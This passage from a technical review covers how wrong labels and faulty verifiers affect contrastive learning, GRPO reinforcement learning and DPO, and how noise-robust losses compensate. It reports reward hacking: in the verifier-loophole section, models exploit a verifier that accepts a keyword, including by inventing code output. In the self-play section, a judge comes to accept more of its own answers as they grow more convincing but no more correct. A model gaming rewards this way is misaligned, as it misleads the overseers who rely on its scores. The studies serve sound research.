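| 60% | 80% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| 80% | 89% | 41.4% | 55.6% |

Wrong labels damage SupCon, though it still outperformed the ordinary classifier at every error rate except 60%. It compares less well with SimCLR, which forms its pairs without using labels. Cui and colleagues found that SupCon was ahead when few labels were wrong but deteriorated sharply as errors increased.

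Yi, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* that false pairs come to dominate the gradient once the items in correct pairs have moved close together, much as wrong labels do late in ordinary training.

### When a contrastive loss tolerates wrong labels

Cui and colleagues worked out when labels with random errors still lead to the same best model as correct ones. Under the assumptions behind the formula for pairs, the expected loss on the faulty labels is

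$$\tilde{R} = wR + (1-w)\,\Delta R, \qquad w = \left(1 - \frac{C\gamma}{C-1}\right)^2$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss with correct labels, and $\Delta R$ is the expected loss when the matches are random pairs of images. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, $w$ is 0.31, so random pairing makes up 69% of what the model trains on. If $\Delta R$ were the same for every model, it would not affect which one is best. The loss would then tolerate any error rate below

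$$\gamma < \frac{C-1}{C}$$

or 90% for ten classes, the same limit as in Toner and Storkey's result for ordinary classification.

The theorem assumes that the classes are equally common, that errors are spread evenly and don't depend on the image, and that $\Delta R$ is constant. InfoNCE doesn't meet the last condition, because its loss on random pairs changes with how the model arranges the vectors. SupCon uses InfoNCE, so the 90% limit doesn't apply to it. Cui and colleagues designed a modified loss that meets the condition when there are very many pairs. It raised accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7% when 80% of the labels were wrong.

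Another version of the proof covers errors that favour particular classes, but only if the right label is still more common than any single wrong one, so it doesn't cover errors caused by an outdated guideline.

Pretraining without labels gives less protection against such errors too. Ghosh and Lan tested networks pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy was 67.9% when they replaced half the labels at random, but 54.3% when they changed only 40%, always to one particular related class. Good pretraining may even make a systematic error easier to learn, for instance if the network has already grouped together X-rays with faint fractures that the reference labels miss.

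## Reinforcement learning graded against a wrong answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the reference only determines which of them earn a reward. A wrong reference can therefore reinforce a mistake only if the model already makes that mistake sometimes.

### How GRPO turns a reference into an update

Most work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the verifier compares each one with the reference and gives it a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO then standardizes the rewards within the group. The result is each answer's advantage:

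$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model answers the drug question 16 times. It gives drug A (outdated, but the reference) twice, drug B (correct) ten times and drug C (wrong) four times. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331:

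| Answer | Times given | Advantage when the reference is A | Advantage if the reference were B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2.65 | −1.29 |
| B | 10 | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| C | 4 | −0.38 | −1.29 |

If $m$ of $G$ answers match the reference, each match has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$. A single match among 16 answers has an advantage of +3.87, so training very strongly reinforces a lucky guess that matches a wrong reference. If no answer matches, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the prompt produces no update. With groups of 16, this happens in about 19% of groups if the model gives the reference answer 10% of the time, and in 85% if it gives that answer only 1% of the time.

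Likelihood training does the opposite, pushing hardest on references that the model finds improbable. For one-step answers and very large groups, GRPO's average push on each answer's score equals the likelihood push multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}}$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of the reference. The factor is a third when $p_r$ is 0.1 and a tenth when it is 0.01. A reference that contradicts what the model knows thus does less damage per step at first, but the protection fades as the wrong answer becomes more common. At a probability of one half, the two methods push equally hard.

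Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference inactive if the model never produces it and active if it does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong references. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8 before training and changed as follows:

| Wrong references | Score, inactive | Score, active |
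|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive references mostly wasted effort, while active ones eventually left the model worse than before training. When 30% to 70% of the references were wrong, the two types differed by less than two points in mathematics but by more on tests of other subjects (at 50%, the scores were 57.2 with inactive references and 49.1 with active ones). The experiment may exaggerate the harm from active references, because Yang and colleagues picked them from the model's current mistakes as training went on, whereas a model can stop giving a wrong answer that stays fixed.

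### When rewards point the wrong way

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when an unreliable verifier still improves a model. Their result depends on a single number:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that earn the reward. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that earn it. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a $J$ of 0. In a simplified model of GRPO with one good and one bad kind of answer, the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes at the rate

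$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so errors die out when $J$ is above zero and take over when it is below. The formula also gives no change when $p$ is 1, because a model that never produces a right answer has nothing to reinforce.

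Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the verifier's decisions. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems.

| $J$ | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs rewarded | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
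| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The reversal at $J = 0$ is sharp. Rad and colleagues also argue that when $J$ is positive, errors only slow learning and don't change where it ends, but their runs were too short to show the noisy models catching up. By their analysis, the end point depends on $J$ if training penalizes drifting from the starting model.

These figures describe a verifier that errs at the same rate on every prompt. A wrong reference is different because it spoils every verdict on its own prompt. When the answer key says A, no correct answer to the drug question ever earns a reward, so TPR is 0. The model's wrong answers are A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.3, so FPR is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and $J$ is −0.25. If the model never gave A, $J$ would be 0. It cannot be positive while the reference is wrong and the verifier demands a match. (Tests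 that reject only some correct programs can still have a positive $J$.)

Averaging $J$ over a dataset hides this. If 50 of 1,000 prompts have a $J$ of −0.25 and the rest have a perfect verifier, the average is 0.94, but the rewards on those 50 prompts still favour the wrong answer. $J$ falls further on those prompts as A becomes more common among the model's wrong answers.

### When other prompts outvote the error

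That calculation treats each prompt separately, but all the prompts in a batch change the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much this matters in training that uses the model's most common answer as the reference, which is often wrong. In batches of 64 or more prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In one model's first training batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 prompts. The update should still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other prompts improved the model's mathematics in general.

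Wrong references partly cancel out unless they push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to about ten times the strength of one, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the rewards at random and found that the average update still pointed the right way. When they instead reversed the same share for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the average update no longer pointed the right way.

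A withdrawn guideline is more like that rule than like random errors. Training rewards the older advice on every question the guideline covers, so the errors reinforce one another. Wilson and colleagues expect that correct prompts will no longer outweigh the errors when many references share a misconception, or when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate.

A pattern that earns undeserved rewards can come to dominate a model's answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound working, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the output. Final accuracy was 64.3% for "Certainly"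 and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). Egashira and colleagues found that the verifier's overall error rate did not predict which outcome followed, and that accuracy could collapse even if the verifier rarely erred at the start. Verifiers that wrongly rejected a particular format did much less harm, because the model learned to avoid it.

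### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that ignored its answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Training with correct references raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards have a $J$ of 0, so the theory predicts no improvement. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

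Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how far an update can change a token's probability, often about 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. The limit therefore restricts increases in rare tokens but not in common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen habits the model already has. Here the useful habit was reasoning in the style of computer code.

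*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the training activates memorized answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that did not appear among the model's listed sources, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

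Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved. Correct references would still be needed whether the explanation is habit or memory, because in both cases the rewards only bring out something the model learned earlier.

### Training on answers that really are wrong

Shao and colleagues had also trained the model on references that were supposedly all incorrect, and its MATH-500 accuracy came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct ones. The supposedly incorrect references were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had not matched the original answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In other cases, the matching program had not matched the same answer written in a different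 form.

They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a matching program and a second model to remove references that agreed with any of those answers. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The cleaned set may still contain some correct references, which would make the measured damage too small. If only 16.4% of the original references had been correct, a random sample of 20 would include 8 or more correct ones about 1% of the time.

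Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set with GRPO. Compared with training on correct references, accuracy fell by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on problems from AIME (a harder competition), and 8.5 on problems from AMC (another competition). The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When they mixed right and wrong references, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all wrong.

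The wrong references also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. It slightly outperformed the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems with several attempts. Its answers were also shorter. A developer comparing reward curves would still have preferred this run. Its average training reward was 149% higher than in the run with correct references, because the model had supplied the wrong answers itself and could easily repeat them.

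A prompt with a wrong reference has a $J$ of zero or below, so the simplified theory predicts at best no improvement from training on it. The slight gain with one attempt per problem probably came from general habits, such as boxing the answer, which the model could learn even when wrong results were rewarded.

Random references did far more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because the model should seldom match the random number, and a group without a match produces no update. Zhu and Kang do not explain the collapse in detail. A likely reason is that the few matches each get a very large advantage, and all they have in common is that the model guessed a small whole number.

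To study human errors, Zhu and Kang drew 600 random examples from the training set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset. One researcher proposed each correction, a second checked it, and another settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate.

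This is the most direct evidence of how much ordinary human mistakes harm reinforcement learning. The test set also contained errors. Another group had corrected 161 of its 498 examples, but Jin and colleagues, a team that included Zhu and Kang, counted 263 faulty examples in the same set. If annotators made the same kinds of mistake in the training and test sets, the remaining errors would favour models trained on the original data, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

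### Why the experiments disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got a much more reassuring result. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed the test results for all the answers in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average test score stayed within one point of the score with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems, and the true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

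Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A$$

Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up. At a 20% error rate, a typical problem gets eight correct updates and two reversed ones in ten passes, which leaves 60% of the usual push in the right direction. A problem with a wrong reference answer gets no correct updates, however many passes there are. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not model such persistent errors, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws the same distinction.

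In another reassuring result, reported by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A reversed reward favours every wrong answer to a question equally, whereas a wrong reference favours one particular answer, which in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data was one the model already tended to give. The effect of reversed rewards also depends on the model, since Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

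The results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. With 10% wrong references, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points. At 50%, random reversals are actually worse, because they leave nothing to learn from. When half of Zhu and Kang's references were wrong, the other half still gave correct rewards, and five modified versions of GRPO ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct data. (Some of the modifications aim to correct for label errors, but none gave a consistent improvement.)

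Random reversals weaken learning on every problem, while wrong references concentrate the harm on particular problems, where an average benchmark score can hide it.

### Rewards without a reference

A developer with an unreliable answer key could instead reward whichever answer is most common in the group. In the drug example, this would reward B, so the model would improve despite the wrong reference. If the model had started out favouring A, the same method would have reinforced A. Gupta and Joshi report that such training helps on small sets of problems but eventually collapses on large ones. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

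Another option is to let a language model judge the answers. Zhou (2026) tested this with self-play in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the references. Training then used direct preference optimization, not GRPO, to favour accepted answers over rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8% while true accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%, because the wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded matches with the correct reference instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the acceptance rate did not inflate.

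The gap is close to the largest possible, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed true accuracy by at most $1-a$, where $a$ is the share of answers that are correct. Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning step by step to keep accuracy low. In a test that allowed such reasoning, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points. The gap can be much larger on hard problems, which models often get wrong.

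A panel of models from three different families, all of which had to approve an answer, still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing worked far better than adding judges. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the other answer throughout, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution.

This works only if the judge can solve the problem, as Qwen3 could for about 93% of these questions. On programming tasks, the procedure made the smallest judge less reliable because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge that had learned from the withdrawn guideline would also fail on the drug question, because it would write A and then reward it.

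## Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

Developers often suspect that some of their labels are wrong without knowing which ones. They can change the loss so that a wrong label does less harm. Each such loss depends on an assumption about the errors, usually that they are random, or at least that the model can learn enough from the correct labels for its predictions to differ from the wrong ones.

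### A known flip rate

Suppose that a known share $\varepsilon$ of preference pairs point the wrong way, at random. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, allows for an error in every pair. If $\ell(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$ is the usual loss for a pair with margin $m$, the conservative loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a probable one. Plain DPO raises a pair's margin with strength $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. The conservative version has strength $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero at

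$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

or 2.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Above that margin, training pulls the model back, so it can't grow ever more certain about a single pair.

However, smoothing doesn't undo the flips. If 10% of a group of similar pairs are reversed, plain DPO already settles at a margin of 2.2, because the reversed pairs limit how far the margin grows. Conservative DPO allows for the same errors a second time and settles at 1.5.

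Robust DPO, the method introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the plain loss on correct labels. The table shows the calculation for a pair whose margin in favor of the truly better response is 2.2:

| Loss | If the label is right | If it is reversed | Average |
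|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, 10% flips | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Robust DPO, 10% flips | −0.17 | 2.58 | 0.11 |
| Robust DPO, 40% flips | −4.29 | 6.70 | 0.11 |

The robust average is correct at both flip rates, but at 40% it is a small difference between large numbers. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ multiplies the loss by 1.25 at a 10% flip rate and by 5 at 40%. This constant factor doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, but each pair becomes noisier evidence of which model that is. According to the paper's bound, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as plain DPO with correct labels, or 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times at 40%.

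In the paper's main test, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of which had reversed labels. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. With these faulty labels, robust DPO reached 0.99, plain DPO 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Plain DPO with correct labels also reached 0.99. The task was easy because the researchers had dropped pairs whose two reviews scored almost the same.

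### Weaker pushes in likelihood training

Cross-entropy pushes a reference's score up by $1-p$, where $p$ is the reference's probability under the model, so many wrong references get a strong push. Mean absolute error uses the loss $1-p$ instead of $-\ln p$, which changes the push to $p(1-p)$. Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018, lies between the two. Its loss is

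$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

and its push is $p^q(1-p)$. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ nears 0 and equals mean absolute error when $q$ is 1.

Transition-matrix correction takes a different approach. The developer supplies the matrix $T$ of error rates, and the loss for a label $r$ is then

$$-\ln \sum_i T_{ir}\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for answer $i$. The model has to predict what the label will be, errors included, and its own probabilities remain estimates of the truth.

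The next table shows the push on the reference when there are three possible answers. The matrix for the last row is set for an error rate of 10%, with the wrong labels split evenly between the other two answers.

| Loss | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q$ = 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
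| Transition matrix, 10% errors | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The middle column describes drug A, the outdated reference that the model starts at 0.1. Mean absolute error cuts its push to a tenth.

Mean absolute error also has a guarantee against wrong labels. Its losses $1-p_k$ over all $K$ possible answers add up to $K-1$ whatever the model predicts. Errors spread evenly over the wrong answers therefore don't change which model has the lowest expected loss, as long as the error rate is below $(K-1)/K$. Toner and Storkey found the same limit for accuracy scores.

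This slows learning, because a correct reference label that the model initially gives a probability of 0.01 also gets only a hundredth of the usual gradient. A transition matrix preserves more of the gradient, but its entries have to be estimated, and it normally applies the same error rates to every input.

If the developer knew that references on this topic give A whenever the truth is B, and put that in the matrix, the label "A" would raise B's score by 0.26 and A's by only 0.04, because the model already scores B higher. But a developer who knew this could correct the reference instead.

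### Weights for individual pairs

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which multiplies each pair's push by a weight that rises with the model's agreement with the label. The method doesn't need a flip rate. At the default setting, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)$, so the push is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, the same form as in mean absolute error. In the earlier example of 10 reversed pairs with margins of −3 and 90 sound pairs with margins of +3, the reversed pairs account for 69% of the total push in plain DPO and 10% in Dr. DPO.

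Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chat replies, and reversed some of the training pairs. They then measured how often the model ranked new pairs as the annotators had:

| Pairs reversed | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
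| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO had most of its advantage over plain DPO before any pairs were reversed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset, which is plausible but hard to check. As the share of reversed pairs rose from 0% to 40%, Dr. DPO lost 7.4 points and plain DPO lost 8.4, so the method only slightly slowed the decline.

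Two related methods also limit the influence of suspect pairs. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering, so it can drop a pair but cannot reverse its label. Hölder-DPO uses a loss that makes a pair's influence on training shrink toward zero when the model's disagreement with the label is extreme.

RE-PO can reverse a pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct from the model's own prediction and the annotator's reliability:

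$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability that the chosen response is better, and $\eta$ is the share of the annotator's labels that are right. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.9. If the model rates both responses as equally likely to be better ($p$ = 0.5), $w$ is 0.9. If $p$ is only 0.05, $w$ drops to 0.32, and training gives more weight to the reversed label than to the original. The method then resets each annotator's $\eta$ to the average $w$ of their labels and repeats.

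Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference system. Compared with DPO, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. Hölder-DPO scored 30.1% and 39.3%, so it did worse than DPO on Llama. These runs used datasets without artificially flipped labels, so they don't show how the gain varies with the error rate. The datasets also didn't identify annotators, and RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's work. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised the Llama model's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

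### Two methods from 2026, step by step

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) allows each preference pair to be correct, reversed or a tie. Training starts as plain DPO so that the margins can become informative. The method then standardizes each pair's margin by subtracting the running average and dividing by the spread, and converts the result, $z$, into a weight for each of the three possibilities. With equal starting scores and both temperature settings at 1, a pair with $z = -2$ gets 96% for "reversed" and 2% each for "correct" and "tie". At $z = 0$, each gets a third.

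The method uses the weights to mix three losses: the usual one, its reverse, and one that pulls the margin towards zero. It then blends this mixture with the plain DPO loss. The more even the weights, the closer the result stays to plain DPO.

Because the method subtracts the average margin, it can treat a pair as probably reversed even when the model's prediction matches its label. For example, if the average margin is 3 and the spread is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a $z$ of −2.

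*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) avoids this. Its method, RW-DPO, first completes a full DPO run, then divides each margin by the spread without subtracting the average, so a negative value still means the model disagrees with the label. Every pair keeps a weight of 1 unless its value falls below a cutoff, which was −0.85 in the paper's language-model tests. With that cutoff, the update formula gives first-round weights of 0.91, 0.66 and 0.60 for values of −1, −2 and −3.

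RW-DPO then trains again, treating a label with weight $w$ as correct with probability $w$ and reversed with probability $1-w$. A weight of $0.5$ removes the pair's influence, and a weight of $0$ completely reverses its label. The method recalculates the weights from the new margins and repeats. In the language-model tests, the settings kept all the weights above $0.5$, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspect pairs but did not reverse any.

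Luo and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 20,000 pairs with random flips. The conservative and robust versions received the true flip rate. A separate scoring model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Pairs reversed | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
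|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods held steady while plain DPO lost more than 15 points, but it is less clear why. Luo and colleagues knew which pairs they had reversed, so they could check where each method's corrections went. RW-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as chance would predict. PLC-DPO's fell on them no more often than chance, yet it scored just as well, so finding the reversed pairs can't be the whole explanation. A uniform allowance for error can't be either, because conservative DPO makes one and did worse than plain DPO.

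Cho and colleagues got better detection in their own test, in which 20% of pairs were corrupted. A corrupted pair received a higher "reversed" weight than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time. Their comparison across flip rates leaves out plain DPO and uses 80 questions, so each question accounts for 1.25 points.

Having only one label per pair also limits what any method can learn. Suppose that 90% of careful annotators would prefer B to A. Luo and colleagues prove that if reversed and sound labels were equally common, even someone who knew this figure would be wrong 10% of the time about whether a single label had been reversed. A method can classify every pair correctly only if the true margins grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, the margin must be about 10, which means that only about one careful annotator in 20,000 would disagree.

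### Correcting the rewards in GRPO

A verifier can reward a wrong answer, with probability $\rho^+$, or reject a correct one, with probability $\rho^-$. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that a model that answers correctly with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$$

The factor in brackets is the $J$ from Rad and colleagues' analysis. If $\rho^+$ is 0.1, $\rho^-$ is 0.2 and half the answers are correct, the errors shrink the average advantage by about 30%.

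Random verifier errors also lower the accuracy at which training settles, by an amount that depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a model that starts at 30% accuracy, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of about 64% when $\beta$ is 1, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect verifier. When $\beta$ is 0.1, both end above 99.9%, so with a weak penalty the errors mostly just slow training.

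Subtracting $\rho^+$ from each reward and dividing by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ gives the true reward on average, but this would have no effect in GRPO, because standardizing the rewards within a group cancels any constant shift or scale. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimate the two error rates and use them to correct the advantage before each update. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, compared with using the same reward models uncorrected. In one test with artificial errors, a small Llama model did better with the correction than with perfect rewards, so the correction may also help in ways unrelated to the errors.

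The theory requires $J$ to be positive, but it is zero or negative on a prompt with a wrong reference. A correction based on the average error rate would slightly strengthen the push towards the wrong answer on such a prompt. This may be one reason why modified versions of GRPO did not match the performance of training on clean data in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong references.

### When the model has learned the error

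Most tests of these methods reverse labels at random. The model then learns the right preference from the majority of similar pairs, so its disagreement with a label is good evidence that the label is wrong. The evidence is much weaker when the label contains information that is new to the model. If drug A had just replaced drug B as the recommended treatment, a model that still preferred B would disagree with the correct label just as strongly as a model that had learned to prefer A would disagree with an outdated one.

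Starting with plain DPO gives the model a chance to learn such lessons before weighting begins. When Cho and colleagues removed the initial phase and the blending with plain DPO, their method's average win rate against plain DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%. But the initial phase doesn't protect every correct label. In Luo and colleagues' language-model tests, RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the reversed pairs and 11% to 13% of the correctly labeled ones. With a 10% flip rate, roughly three-quarters of the flagged pairs were therefore correctly labeled.

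Systematic errors can make these corrections counterproductive. Suppose 90% of the pairs about a condition prefer drug A, following the old guideline, and 10% come from annotators who know the new one and prefer drug B. Plain DPO settles at a margin of 2.2 in favor of A. If a developer assumes a random flip rate of 10% and switches to robust DPO, the corrected loss treats the only correct labels as errors and cancels them exactly, so the margin for A can grow without limit. RE-PO with its reliability fixed at 0.9 also treats the correct labels as errors, and the margin can again grow without limit.

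Cho and colleagues acknowledge that margins may be misleading when the model and the starting model share systematic errors. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Learning Where It Matters*, which flipped preference pairs based on reply length. When at least 20% of the pairs were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. This is probably because the model had learned to prefer short replies and Dr. DPO then gave less weight to the pairs that contradicted that preference.

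The paper's own method, GAPO, declined only gradually. For each batch, it nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. This should help against an error that affects a large part of every batch, such as a length bias. An outdated guideline that affects a few pairs in a thousand would hardly change the direction of the nudge, so GAPO would be unlikely to give those pairs less weight.

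Luo and colleagues simulated errors that depended on a feature of the input. They measured the angle between the preferences each method learned and the true ones, which reflects how well the method ranks responses. The angle was 0.591 for plain DPO, 0.566 for RW-DPO and 0.153 for training on correct labels. RW-DPO had the smallest angle of the methods that did not see the correct labels, but it closed only about 6% of the gap between plain DPO and training on correct labels. Their proof that RW-DPO recovers the true preferences assumes that the first DPO run points in roughly the right direction, and they note that even a minority of input-dependent errors can prevent the first run from doing so.

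In principle, weighting the labels could correct a systematic error. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the weights needed when the error rate varies with the input. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer drug B but 80% of the labels prefer drug A, each label for B has to count 36 times as much as a label for A. If every label prefers A, weighting can't help because there are no labels for B to give more weight to.

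Finding the factor of 36 requires some trusted labels. Qu and colleagues do without them by translating each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusting the weights so that the model's preference stays the same. This may help with random flips, the only kind they tested, but a model that has learned the old guideline can prefer drug A just as consistently after the translation.

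## Finding suspect references automatically

A developer can look for wrong references before training, instead of adjusting the loss, and then remove them, correct them or send them to an expert. Such a search can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged references that are wrong, and its recall, the share of all wrong references that it flags. If a search flags 100 of 1,000 references, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%.

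### Confident learning, step by step

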